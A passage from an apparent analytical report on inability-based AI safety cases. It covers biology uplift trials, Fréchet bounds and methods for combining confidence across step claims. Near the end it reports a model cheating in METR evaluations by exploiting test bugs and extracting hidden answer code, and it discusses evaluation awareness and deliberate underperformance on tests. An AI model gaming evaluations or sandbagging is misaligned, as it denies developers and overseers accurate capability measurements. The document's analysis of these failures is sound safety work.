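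The preregistered main endpoint was completion of three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five people without models (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task. The success rates for every task except cell culture were calculated here from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
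|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks together | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
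| RNA quantification | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not support a step claim. A significant result would have shown that models help, whereas a developer has to show that they help by less than a limit, which depends on the upper end of the interval. The trial supports a claim that the models raised such novices' success rate by no more than 10 percentage points for cloning and 20 for virus production. It does not support a limit of 5 points on any task. If the limit is a success rate rather than an increase, the upper ends for novices with models are about 25% for cloning, 28% for virus production and 19% for RNA quantification (own calculation, using Wilson's method, as in the trial).

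The evidence is weaker for a claim that the models gave no help at all. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages across four tasks, more people in the model group reached the stage. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

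They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people finished. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a 1.42-fold increase in success, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This could support a claim that the models of the time did not triple a novice's chance at such a task, but it does not rule out a doubling. Even the central estimate would matter over a long process, because if each of six steps became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of finishing would rise about eightfold (own calculation). The pooled figure also depends on treating the tasks as samples from one family, so it is weak evidence about a step that resembles none of them.

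The intervals are wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the non-profit that ran the trial, also notes that with about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. It recommends looking at single tasks, where success rates nearer 50% make differences easier to detect. Cell culture and many intermediate stages had such rates, but three of the five tasks had rates below 20%. To rule out a rise of 2 percentage points from a baseline of 6%, a trial would need roughly 760 people in each group, even if it observed no difference (own calculation).

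### Gaps that more participants do not close

Even with 760 people in each group, the trial would still have tested stand-ins for the real tasks. In some ways success was easier than in reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, and the researchers simplified the cloning. In other ways it was harder, because participants could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue past eight weeks. The proxy gap can therefore make real-world success look more or less likely than it is, so a reviewer has to consider each difference separately.

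Comparing an easy proxy with a closer one gives some idea of how large the easy proxy's error is. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial found no effect that large. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, at a time when nobody knew whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. A developer who relied on written tests would have overestimated the help, which is an error on the safe side. Proxies that underestimate the help are the danger to an inability argument, because the model fails the test but helps with the real step.

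One way to estimate that danger is to collect past cases in which researchers ran both a cheap proxy and a more realistic test, and count how often the model passed the limit only in the realistic one. Such a record grows slowly, and testing more participants on the cheap proxy does not add to it. If this happened in none of ten comparisons, its rate would be below 26% with 95% confidence, by the same formula as before (own calculation).

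Narrowing the user gap requires different participants. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Prior experience did not noticeably change how much the models helped with cell culture, but the researchers could check this only for that task and within a narrow range of experience. The trial therefore cannot support a claim about trained biologists, who may gain more. The main analysis also counts the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so a reviewer worried about determined actors should look at the results for those who stayed.

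Skill with the model is another part of the user gap. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and recent models alone 55% to 61%. The novices evidently failed to use much of what the models could do, and would have scored higher by simply passing on the models' answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. However, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, so more prompting alone might not have closed the gap. Developers can estimate the gap by adding a group thoroughly trained in using the model, or one whose members already have the stated actor's skills.

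Later improvement is the hardest part to bound, because the improved model does not exist when the test is run. A developer can approximate that model by giving testers the time, money and data that a real actor might have and letting them fine-tune the current model and attach tools, and can then repeat the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents built on language models outperformed the median expert on several computer-based tasks, which a trial of people using chatbots would not reveal. The repeated trial covers only the improvements that testers thought of, so the claim also needs a margin below its limit and an expiry date.

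The models in the laboratory trial changed while it ran, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arriving in its last weeks. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, and Hong and colleagues advise against using the results as a worst case. Whether the results would hold for newer models depends on why the novices failed. An analysis of the participants' transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A newer model can remove that obstacle without any change in the user, though better models might change little if the novices failed because they lacked hands-on practice.

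Newer trials have not settled the question. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), some with a pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts who did not know which group had written a plan scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated the probability that each stage would succeed. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. Nobody carried out a plan, so the study is further from the real steps than the laboratory trial. Its definition of material uplift also requires statistical significance, so in the other three domains a developer would still have to show that the upper end of the interval lies below the limit.

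### Putting numbers on judgement

The experts in that study estimated probabilities that nobody could measure, and a reviewer has to do the same for the proxy gap, the user gap and later improvement. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The 27% is well above the upper end of the 95% interval for the model group, which is 13% (own calculation). The ratio of the two predictions, 2.25, is still consistent with the data, because the interval for that ratio extends to 2.62. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial was too small to show whether they misjudged the models' relative effect.

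The Delphi method is a standard way to combine such judgements. Experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance gave a probability, and the process stopped after five rounds or once the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

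To validate the procedure, they ran it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The procedure's probabilities were better calibrated (closer to the observed frequencies) than those of the site's human forecasters. The instances also tended to disagree more on questions they got wrong, although this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

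They then applied it to eight defeaters of the cyber template. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 73% for the concern that attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation. The eighth, the concern that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, received 19%. The standard deviations over ten repetitions were between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this in the procedure's favour because reviewers can reproduce the numbers.

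Reproducibility is an advantage over a single expert's hunch, but it does not make the estimates accurate. Fifty copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, and the weighting gives as much weight to stubbornness as to knowledge. Calibration is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, since a forecaster who gives every question the average frequency is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Finally, Metaculus questions have definite answers, whereas there is no agreed test for whether "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has come true. The validation therefore gives little reason to use 73% as the doubt in a step claim. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to mitigate most of these defeaters and suggest combining the models with human experts.

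It is better to ask either kind of panel about an outcome that someone could check. For the proxy gap, the question might be, "If 100 people from this profile attempted the real part after the test group had failed the test piece, how many would succeed?" The panel should answer before seeing the trial results and again afterwards, so that the safety case can report the prior estimate and how much it changed.

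### Whether the numbers mislead

Graydon and Holloway, whose critique Barrett and colleagues summarise, reviewed methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases and concluded that they "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. They found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records, and that some methods gave implausible results. A related objection is that a figure such as 93% implies more precision than the underlying judgement has. In interviews about safety cases, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

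Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead as well. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers have also done damage. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, managers relied on risk estimates that understated engineers' fears about the seals. Their approach openly treats a number as a subjective probability, and reviewers calculate it only after checking the argument's logic and looking for defeaters. They also maintain that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their new method.

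This reply addresses implausible results better than it addresses the demand for validation. A method can combine probabilities correctly but start from bad ones. Showing that reviewers' 90% judgements about AI models are right nine times in ten would take a record of such judgements and their outcomes. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby said that their previous method's absolute values for higher-level claims have little significance and are best used to compare arguments, partly because robust probabilities for the lowest-level claims are hard to get. The new method still takes those probabilities from assessors' estimates. But a release decision with a fixed risk tolerance needs an absolute value, and anyone who approves the model without writing one down still implies that the doubt is small enough.

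The sensible compromise is to calculate the sampling part exactly and give the rest as ranges. In the hobbyist example, suppose the panel puts the proxy doubt between 5% and 20% and the other figures stay the same. The minimum confidence in the step claim then lies between 62% and 73% (own calculation). If the decision is the same at both ends of that range, the imprecision doesn't matter. If it changes, the developer should next test the proxy rather than more hobbyists.

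## Adding up the doubts across all the steps

After estimating the doubt in each step claim, d₁ to dₙ, a reviewer still needs to estimate the doubt in the overall claim, D, which is the probability that at least one of the n claims is false. The claim that the list of steps and actors is complete can count as one more claim, with its own doubt. The separate doubts set limits on D but don't determine it, because D also depends on how much the claims tend to fail together.

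### The smallest and largest possible total

If step claim 3 is false, then at least one claim is false, so D is at least d₃. The same goes for every other claim, so D is at least as large as the largest single doubt. For the upper limit, start with two claims:

D = d₁ + d₂ − P(both false)

The last term corrects for double counting, because d₁ and d₂ both include the cases in which the two claims are false together. It can't be negative, so D is at most d₁ + d₂. To add a third claim, treat "claim 1 or claim 2 is false" as a single event and repeat the step. For n claims this gives

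max(d₁, …, dₙ) ≤ D ≤ min(1, d₁ + … + dₙ)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The upper one is the sum rule, which holds however the errors depend on one another. If the errors are independent, the confidences multiply, which is the product rule:

D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

The table shows the total for equal doubts under three assumptions about the errors (own calculation).

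| Doubt in each claim | Number of steps | Errors always occur together | Errors are independent | Errors never occur together (sum rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 5% | 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 1% | 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |

At 1% per step, the last two columns are nearly equal. Multiplying out (1 − d)ⁿ gives 1 − nd plus smaller terms, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), and those terms hardly matter while nd is small. At 5% per step the columns differ more, and both are far above the 5% that holds if the errors always occur together. A reviewer who knows nothing about how the errors are related can say only that the total for ten steps is between 5% and 50%. If the doubt at each step is a range, say from 3% to 8%, the total could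 be anything from 3% to 80%.

The sum of the doubts is also the expected number of false claims, regardless of how the errors depend on each other. For ten claims with 5% doubt each, that number is 0.5. If the errors always occur together, there is a 5% chance that all ten claims are false. If they are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false, with about 1.25 false claims on average in those cases. If they never occur together, there is a 50% chance that exactly one is false (own calculation). The less the errors overlap, the more likely it is that at least one claim is false.

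The total doubt can therefore be higher than it would be if the claims were independent. Suppose an auditor learns that somebody altered exactly one of twenty test records to hide a false step claim, that the other nineteen claims are true, and that nothing shows which record was altered. The doubt in each claim is 5%, but it is certain that one of them is false. The product rule, which assumes independence, would have given 64%. A milder version could easily arise in practice. If testers have a fixed amount of time, using more of it to get the best out of the model on some steps leaves less for the others, so good tests of one step go with poor tests of another. Shared errors usually bring the total below the independent figure, by an amount that depends on how much the evaluations have in common.

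Dependence between errors matters less when one claim is much more doubtful than the rest. With doubts of 20%, 2%, 2% and 2%, the total doubt is between 20% and 26% however the errors are related (own calculation). A reviewer would then learn more from testing the first claim better than from studying dependence.

The bounds also work when the developer doesn't need every claim. In the clock example with the machinist, the cabinet-maker and the teacher, somebody new could build a clock if the model supplied step 2, or if it supplied both metalwork steps, 5 and 6. Suppose a false claim means that the model supplies the step, and each claim has a doubt of 5%. The chance that the claims for steps 5 and 6 are both false is at most 5%, because it can't exceed the doubt in either claim. The chance that the model supplies enough for somebody new to build a clock is then between 5% and 10%, and is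 5.2% if the errors are independent. If the developer needed all three claims, the range would be 5% to 15%, with 14.3% under independence (own calculation).

The developer needs only one of its two metalwork claims to be true, but having two helps little if both rest on the same flawed trial, because they would then fail together. A cause that makes several claims false at once lowers the total doubt when the argument needs all of them, and raises it when any one of them would be enough.

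### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their seven-day shutdown example, a fragment of the cyber template. The fragment has seven components that need a probability: three items of evidence (for detection, revision and shutdown), a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about adding up the time limits. They used invented probabilities, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence. The product rule gave a confidence of about 20% in the main claim. The sum rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

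They then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. No component can fall below 95%, and if one were exactly 95%, the other six would have to be certain. If confidence is equal across all seven, each needs about 99.3% (99.286% under the sum rule and 99.270% under the product rule). They expect this to be extremely hard to reach for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small part of a safety case.

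In deriving the sum rule, Barrett and colleagues say that the sum is exact if the errors are mutually independent. It is exact only if the errors are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can occur together. Two independent claims with 10% doubt each have a 1% chance of both being false, so the total doubt is 19%, and the sum overstates it at 20%. If independence were enough, the sum and product rules would also have required the same confidence, but their requirements differ slightly. The mistake doesn't affect the 99.3%, but it could mislead someone choosing a rule, because Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind both. A reader might then drop the sum rule for claims whose errors share a cause, where it still holds and the product rule may not.

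Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined the fragment and concluded that multiplying its confidences gives an exact result. The chain rule makes the product exact whenever each confidence is conditional on the earlier claims being true. They argue that the fragment's claims already meet this condition, since revision takes five days from detection and shutdown follows revision. In their illustration, three claims have separate confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, which multiply to 61%. If confidence in the second claim rises to 89% given the first, and confidence in the third rises to 95% given the first two, the chain rule gives 76%.

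The chain rule is correct, but it requires the assessor's confidence in the revision claim on the supposition that the monitoring claim is true. The wording "Staff revise the safety case within five days of detecting an attack" describes what happens after a detection, but it doesn't show whether the assessor made that supposition. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may support all three activities. If so, learning that monitoring works well is some evidence that revision will too, and the conditional confidence should be higher than the 81% in the example. The product is exact only if assessors made that supposition when they gave their figures.

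The reviewer can ask how confident they would be in the tenth step claim if the first nine turned out to be true. If the answer is 95%, and the answers for the earlier claims, each conditional on the claims before it, were also 95%, then the reviewer's confidence that all ten are true should be 60%, whether or not the claims are independent. If success on the first nine would make the reviewer trust the test methods more, the later answers should rise above 95%, which raises the total.

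In a 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two rules. For ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, that range is 50% to 60%. The range is too narrow, because when errors occur together the correct figure can be as high as 95%.

### Accepting every claim and doubting the whole

Philosophers know this problem as the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book but writes in the preface that the book will contain mistakes. The author has good reason for both. The author worked carefully on each statement, but readers found errors in the author's previous books, which were careful too. Yet the beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

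Makinson tentatively proposes to distinguish the rationality of each belief from the rationality of the set. On this view, each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but the set is not. He admits that the consequence may be unwelcome, because an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them, and the story gives no indication of which ones.

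The conflict disappears if we replace plain belief with degrees of confidence. An author who is 99% sure of each of 300 statements, with independent errors, should be about 95% sure that the book contains at least one mistake (own calculation). The paradox returns when someone turns those degrees into verdicts. Suppose a review board accepts a step claim once its confidence reaches 95%, and then accepts whatever follows from the accepted claims. After accepting ten step claims, it will accept the overall claim, even though its confidence in that claim may be 60% or less. With twenty, it could accept an overall claim that is certainly false, as in the case of the altered record.

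Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that the rule of conjunction, which lets us infer "A and B" from A and from B, is unreliable in uncertain inference. He partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. The sum rule limits the loss, since each claim added to the conjunction increases the doubt about the whole by at most the doubt about that claim. A board that wants to keep simple verdicts could add up the doubts as it goes along and stop when they reach the largest total it would accept.

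### Whether dividing a claim lowers confidence

Applying these rules to a long argument soon produces very low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby worked through a case in which three claims and a side-claim, each 99% certain, support a conclusion at 96%. Four such conclusions support another at 85%. Two levels further up, where the argument rests on 256 items that are each 99% certain, confidence is below 8%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a more thorough safety case will tend to score worse than a careless one because it has more claims. A developer could go further and say that the drop in confidence is an artefact, since anyone can split a claim into as many pieces as they like.

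Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that the model gives cabinet-makers no significant help with metalwork. A colleague divides metalwork into ten operations (sawing, filing and so on) and writes a claim for each. If the ten claims together mean the same as the original, the reviewer's confidence that all ten are true must still be 95%. The Fréchet bounds then imply that the doubt about each claim is at most 5% and that the ten doubts add up to at least 5%. If the claims are equally likely to be false, the doubt about each is 0.5% when at most one claim can be false, and 0.51% when the errors are independent. The doubt about each can be 5% only if the ten claims are either all true or all false (own calculation).

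A reviewer who assigns a 5% doubt to the whole and also to each of ten independent operations has contradicted herself, because the ten doubts together imply a 40% doubt about the whole. The contradiction doesn't show which judgement to change, but dividing the task is useful because she then has to choose. She may have written "95% confident" on every line of the form out of habit. Or considering filing and sawing separately may have revealed difficulties she overlooked when she thought about metalwork in general, in which case the original 5% was too low.

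The erosion argument therefore works against applying the rules mechanically, with the same doubt for every new line, but it doesn't show that the total for a ten-step case is exaggerated. The total should rise if a new step adds something the earlier claims did not cover, or if the developer evaluates each part separately and each evaluation can go wrong in its own way. One trial of the whole of metalwork with a 5% chance of misleading the reviewer leaves less doubt than ten unrelated trials of its parts with a 5% chance each. Because the evidence is different, having a different doubt about the same claim is not contradictory.

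Together, the step claims are also usually stronger than the conclusion they support, so a developer who is 60% confident that all of them are true can still be much more confident that nobody new will succeed. The developer can claim the higher figure, but has to argue for it from the sets of missing steps.

A more thorough search for steps can raise overall confidence, even though each added claim is another that could be wrong. Suppose a case has nine step claims, each held at 99% confidence, and the reviewer is 90% confident that the list of steps is complete. If errors are independent, overall confidence is 82%. The developer then searches again, finds a tenth step, and tests it to 99%. If the reviewer is now 95% confident that the longer list is complete, overall confidence rises to 86% (own calculation, with invented figures). The tenth claim lowers the figure by about one point, but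 the reviewer's greater confidence in the list raises it by more. Overall confidence could also fall, since finding one omission may suggest that there are others.

The same reasoning explains an odd result in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Under both rules, deleting part of an argument, along with its evidence, raises the calculated confidence in its conclusion. A developer with ten independent claims at 95% each could raise the overall confidence from 60% to 70% by deleting three. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that unless the deleted part was redundant, the conclusion no longer follows from what remains, so someone has to repair the argument. In a case built from steps, the deletion lowers confidence that the list of steps is complete, so a reviewer should re-estimate completeness whenever the list changes.

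Smaller steps can even raise confidence. The aviation software standard DO-178C allows developers of less critical programs to go straight from high-level requirements to code, but calls for an intermediate layer of detailed requirements in more critical ones. The extra layer adds claims that could be false, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it also replaces one long inference with two short ones, which engineers have much better methods of checking. If the long inference deserves 90% confidence and each short one 98%, the longer argument ends at 96% (own calculation, with invented figures). Dividing a harmful process into steps could bring the same benefit if testers can build a more faithful stand-in for one step than for the whole process.

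### An average in place of a sum

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby offered the sum and product rules as two plausible methods and called neither of them correct. In an August 2025 note added to their 2024 paper, they withdrew their recommendation of both rules for general use. They explained in a December 2025 technical report that both rules produce very low values at the top of an argument and largely ignore why a given set of claims supports a conclusion. In their newer method, they choose the calculation based on why the claims support the conclusion.

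If two kinds of evidence support the same claim and fail independently, their doubts can be multiplied together. In one paper's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, so the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The same calculation could apply to a laboratory trial and an expert study that both address step 5 of a process, but not to a trial of step 5 and a trial of step 6, because success in the step 6 trial doesn't reduce doubt about step 5.

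Their method then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the total falls from 99.5% to just under 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying this way amounts to giving the evidence no weight if the two kinds turn out to overlap. But the tests would still support the claim as well as before, so a reviewer should keep at least the 95%.

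If the claims divide up the ground between them, the method takes a weighted average. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first alone, 30% from the second alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the claims about these parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

Multiplying by 99% confidence that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%. Under this rule, ten equally weighted claims at 95% give 95%, and so do a hundred.

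Averages have their own weakness, which Graydon and Holloway pointed out in their critique of confidence methods. Dividing a claim can raise the average, whereas it lowered confidence under the product rule. Suppose an argument has two claims, at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If somebody replaces the first with ten smaller claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that partitions are rarely arbitrary, and that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. But confidence in each part would have to fall to almost exactly 75% to keep the average at 72.5%, and there is no reason to expect that. A better answer is to divide the original claim's weight among its parts. The first claim carried half the weight, so each of its ten parts should carry a twentieth. The average then stays at 72.5% however finely anyone divides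 the claim (own calculation).

A second problem is that an average can hide a weak claim, even when the weights are honest. With nineteen claims at 99% and one at 10%, the average is 94.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a claim at 10% would fail the logical check that comes before any calculation. That answers the extreme case, but a claim at 70% might well pass, particularly if nobody has written the 70% down. The average would then be 97.6%, although the probability that all twenty claims are true is at most 70% (own calculation). If some actors need help only with the step that the weak claim covers, the other nineteen claims give no protection against them.

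Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product where each claim builds on the one before. They also recommend both older rules as supplementary warning signs, because these rules are very sensitive to a weak claim or a large number of claims.

Researchers are still proposing other methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so a reviewer can record whether a low figure comes from unfavourable evidence or a lack of evidence. In its worked example, the conclusion remains somewhat uncertain even when the inputs are fully certain, because the links between the claims are uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby think methods of this kind fit poorly with their own approach, because these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time.

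### What a reported 95% measures

The average rule gives 95% and the sum rule gives 50% for the same ten claims. Both rules follow from the same laws of probability, and their results differ because of what the 95% refers to.

Suppose a reviewer knows that the model's training data includes one specialist manual. The manual covers exactly one of ten steps, each equally likely, and the model cannot help with the other nine. For each step, the reviewer is 95% confident that the manual would be of no real use if it covered that step. The manual has a one-in-ten chance of covering step 4 and, if it does, a 5% chance of being of real use there, so the chance that step claim 4 is false is 0.5%. Since the manual covers only one step, at most one claim can be false, and the sum rule is exact. The ten doubts of 0.5% add up to 5%, the same total as the average rule gives.

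In general, if wᵢ is the weight of part i and dᵢ′ is the doubt within that part, the doubt on the scale of the whole is wᵢdᵢ′, and

D = w₁d₁′ + w₂d₂′ + … + wₙdₙ′

This is the average rule when applied to the dᵢ′ and the sum rule when applied to the products. Mixing the scales can give the wrong total. Adding the ten figures of 5% from the manual example gives 50%, which is ten times too much. Averaging the doubts in ten ordinary step claims, each with a 5% chance of being false outright, gives 5%, which is correct only if the claims are either all true or all false.

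Bloomfield and Rushby's notation makes the scales easy to confuse. Besides the 95% confidence within a part, they define confidence relative to the whole as 95% times the part's weight, or 9.5% for each of ten equal parts. These ten figures sum to 95%. But 9.5% isn't the probability that the step claim is true, which is 99.5% in the manual example, and subtracting 9.5% from one doesn't give a doubt that the sum rule can use.

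In most inability arguments, unlike in the manual example, the model may help with several steps, and more than one step claim can be false at once. A developer could still divide the concern into parts by looking at attempts instead of errors. Suppose ten groups of actors make equally many attempts, each group lacks a different step, and each step claim has an independent 5% chance of being false. By the average rule, the chance that the next attempt comes from somebody the model can help is 5%. Once all ten groups have tried, the chance that at least one of them got the help it needed is 40% (own calculation). Both figures are correct, but the 40% applies to a model on general release, which all ten groups can use.

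The average of 5% per attempt is the right figure if the decision-maker's risk tolerance is a limit on expected harm and the harms from separate attempts add up. Expected harm is then 5% multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm from each, whatever the dependence between the errors. If the tolerance is a limit on the probability that anything of the kind ever happens, the average is too low. Dividing attempts into parts also gets complicated quickly. Two hazards required a third part for everything else, and ten steps allow 1,023 sets of missing steps, so a developer who gives only ten weights is assuming that actors who lack two or more steps don't matter.

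To find out what a reported percentage measures, a reviewer can ask whoever supplied it, "If nothing could go wrong with any of the other steps, how confident would you be in the overall claim?" If someone who reported 95% for each of ten steps answers "95%", each figure is the probability that the step's claim is true, and the reviewer should combine the figures with the sum rule, or with the product rule if there is a case for independence. If they answer "99.5%", each figure is their confidence within a tenth of the concern, and the average rule applies.

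The second answer should prompt a request for the weights and the reasons for them, because the choice of weights can easily hide a weak result. Two claims at 99% and 60% average 79.5% with equal weights. If the developer gives nine tenths of the weight to the better-tested claim, the average rises to 95.1% without any new evidence (own calculation). For actors with different gaps, the weights should come from estimates of how many attempts each group makes, which someone other than the developer can check.

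If the reviewer gets no clear answer, the sum rule is still safe. A doubt within one part of the concern is never smaller than the same doubt measured against the whole concern, so adding the reported doubts may overstate the total but can't understate it. For five claims at 99%, the overstatement is tolerable because the total is at most 5% on either reading. For twenty claims at 95%, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative, and the reviewer can get a useful figure only by finding out what could make several of the claims false at once.

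## Finding errors that several evaluations share

When a developer tests a model on ten steps, the same team usually writes all the prompts, one grader marks the answers, and the same recruits attempt several of the tasks. A problem with the prompts, the grading or the recruits can therefore make many of the claims about individual steps false at once. To find these shared errors, a reviewer can ask what would have gone wrong in the evaluation if each claim were false, and note which answers come up more than once.

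### Causes that reach many steps

Weak elicitation is an obvious candidate for a shared error. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to get a model to perform at its best. Testers who do it badly on step 2 have probably done it badly on steps 5 and 6 too. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a real user. The grader may reject correct answers, or the tasks may measure the wrong thing. The developer may also have underestimated the model's general capabilities, for instance by carrying over conclusions from its predecessor, which would make every estimate too low.

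An unrepresentative pool of users has the same effect. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the same participants attempted all five tasks. If a determined actor would try harder than they did, the trial understated success on every task, and repeating one task with similar people would not reveal the problem.

In June 2026, evaluators ran into several of these problems with one model. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard practice,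 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

The 95% interval for the lowest estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours and contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for chance variation in the results but not for a wrong decision about how to score a cheat. If a developer applies one scoring rule to ten steps, an error in that rule affects all ten claims. A cheat doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task properly. For an inability argument, the cautious course is to count the cheat as a success, or to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often models cheat, so using the same template for every step could shift all the results.

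METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This was a reasonable fallback, but an error in either would affect every conclusion drawn from it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had increased. Their tests looked for covert misbehaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models hide abilities. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. The cheating that METR caught would have raised the model's scores. A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly in them is a greater threat to an inability argument,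 because it could fail every step and make all ten claims look well supported. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. Failure on all ten steps by a model that recognises tests deserves similar suspicion.

### Splitting the doubt into shared and separate parts

Nuclear engineers have long faced a similar problem, since one bad maintenance procedure can disable all of a power station's backup pumps. In the beta-factor method, analysts attribute a fraction, beta, of each component's failure probability to causes that would disable the whole group, and treat the rest as independent.

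The same model works for step claims. Let c be the probability of a shared error that makes every step claim false. If there is no shared error, each claim is false independently with probability e. The doubt in each claim, d, and the overall doubt for n claims, D, are then

d = c + (1 − c)e

D = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)ⁿ

The second formula holds because all n claims are true only if there is no shared error and each claim also escapes its own separate error. The chance that two given claims are both false is

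P(both false) = c + (1 − c)e²

If ten claims each carry a 5% doubt, and half of that doubt comes from a shared error, then c is 2.5% and e must be 2.56%. The overall doubt is about 25%, compared with 40% if all the errors were independent. But the chance that two given claims are both false is about ten times higher, at 2.6% instead of 0.25%. The table varies the shared fraction and keeps the doubt in each claim at 5% (own calculation).

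| Shared fraction of each doubt | At least one of ten claims false | Two given claims both false | Three given claims all false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 10% | 37.4% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 24.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
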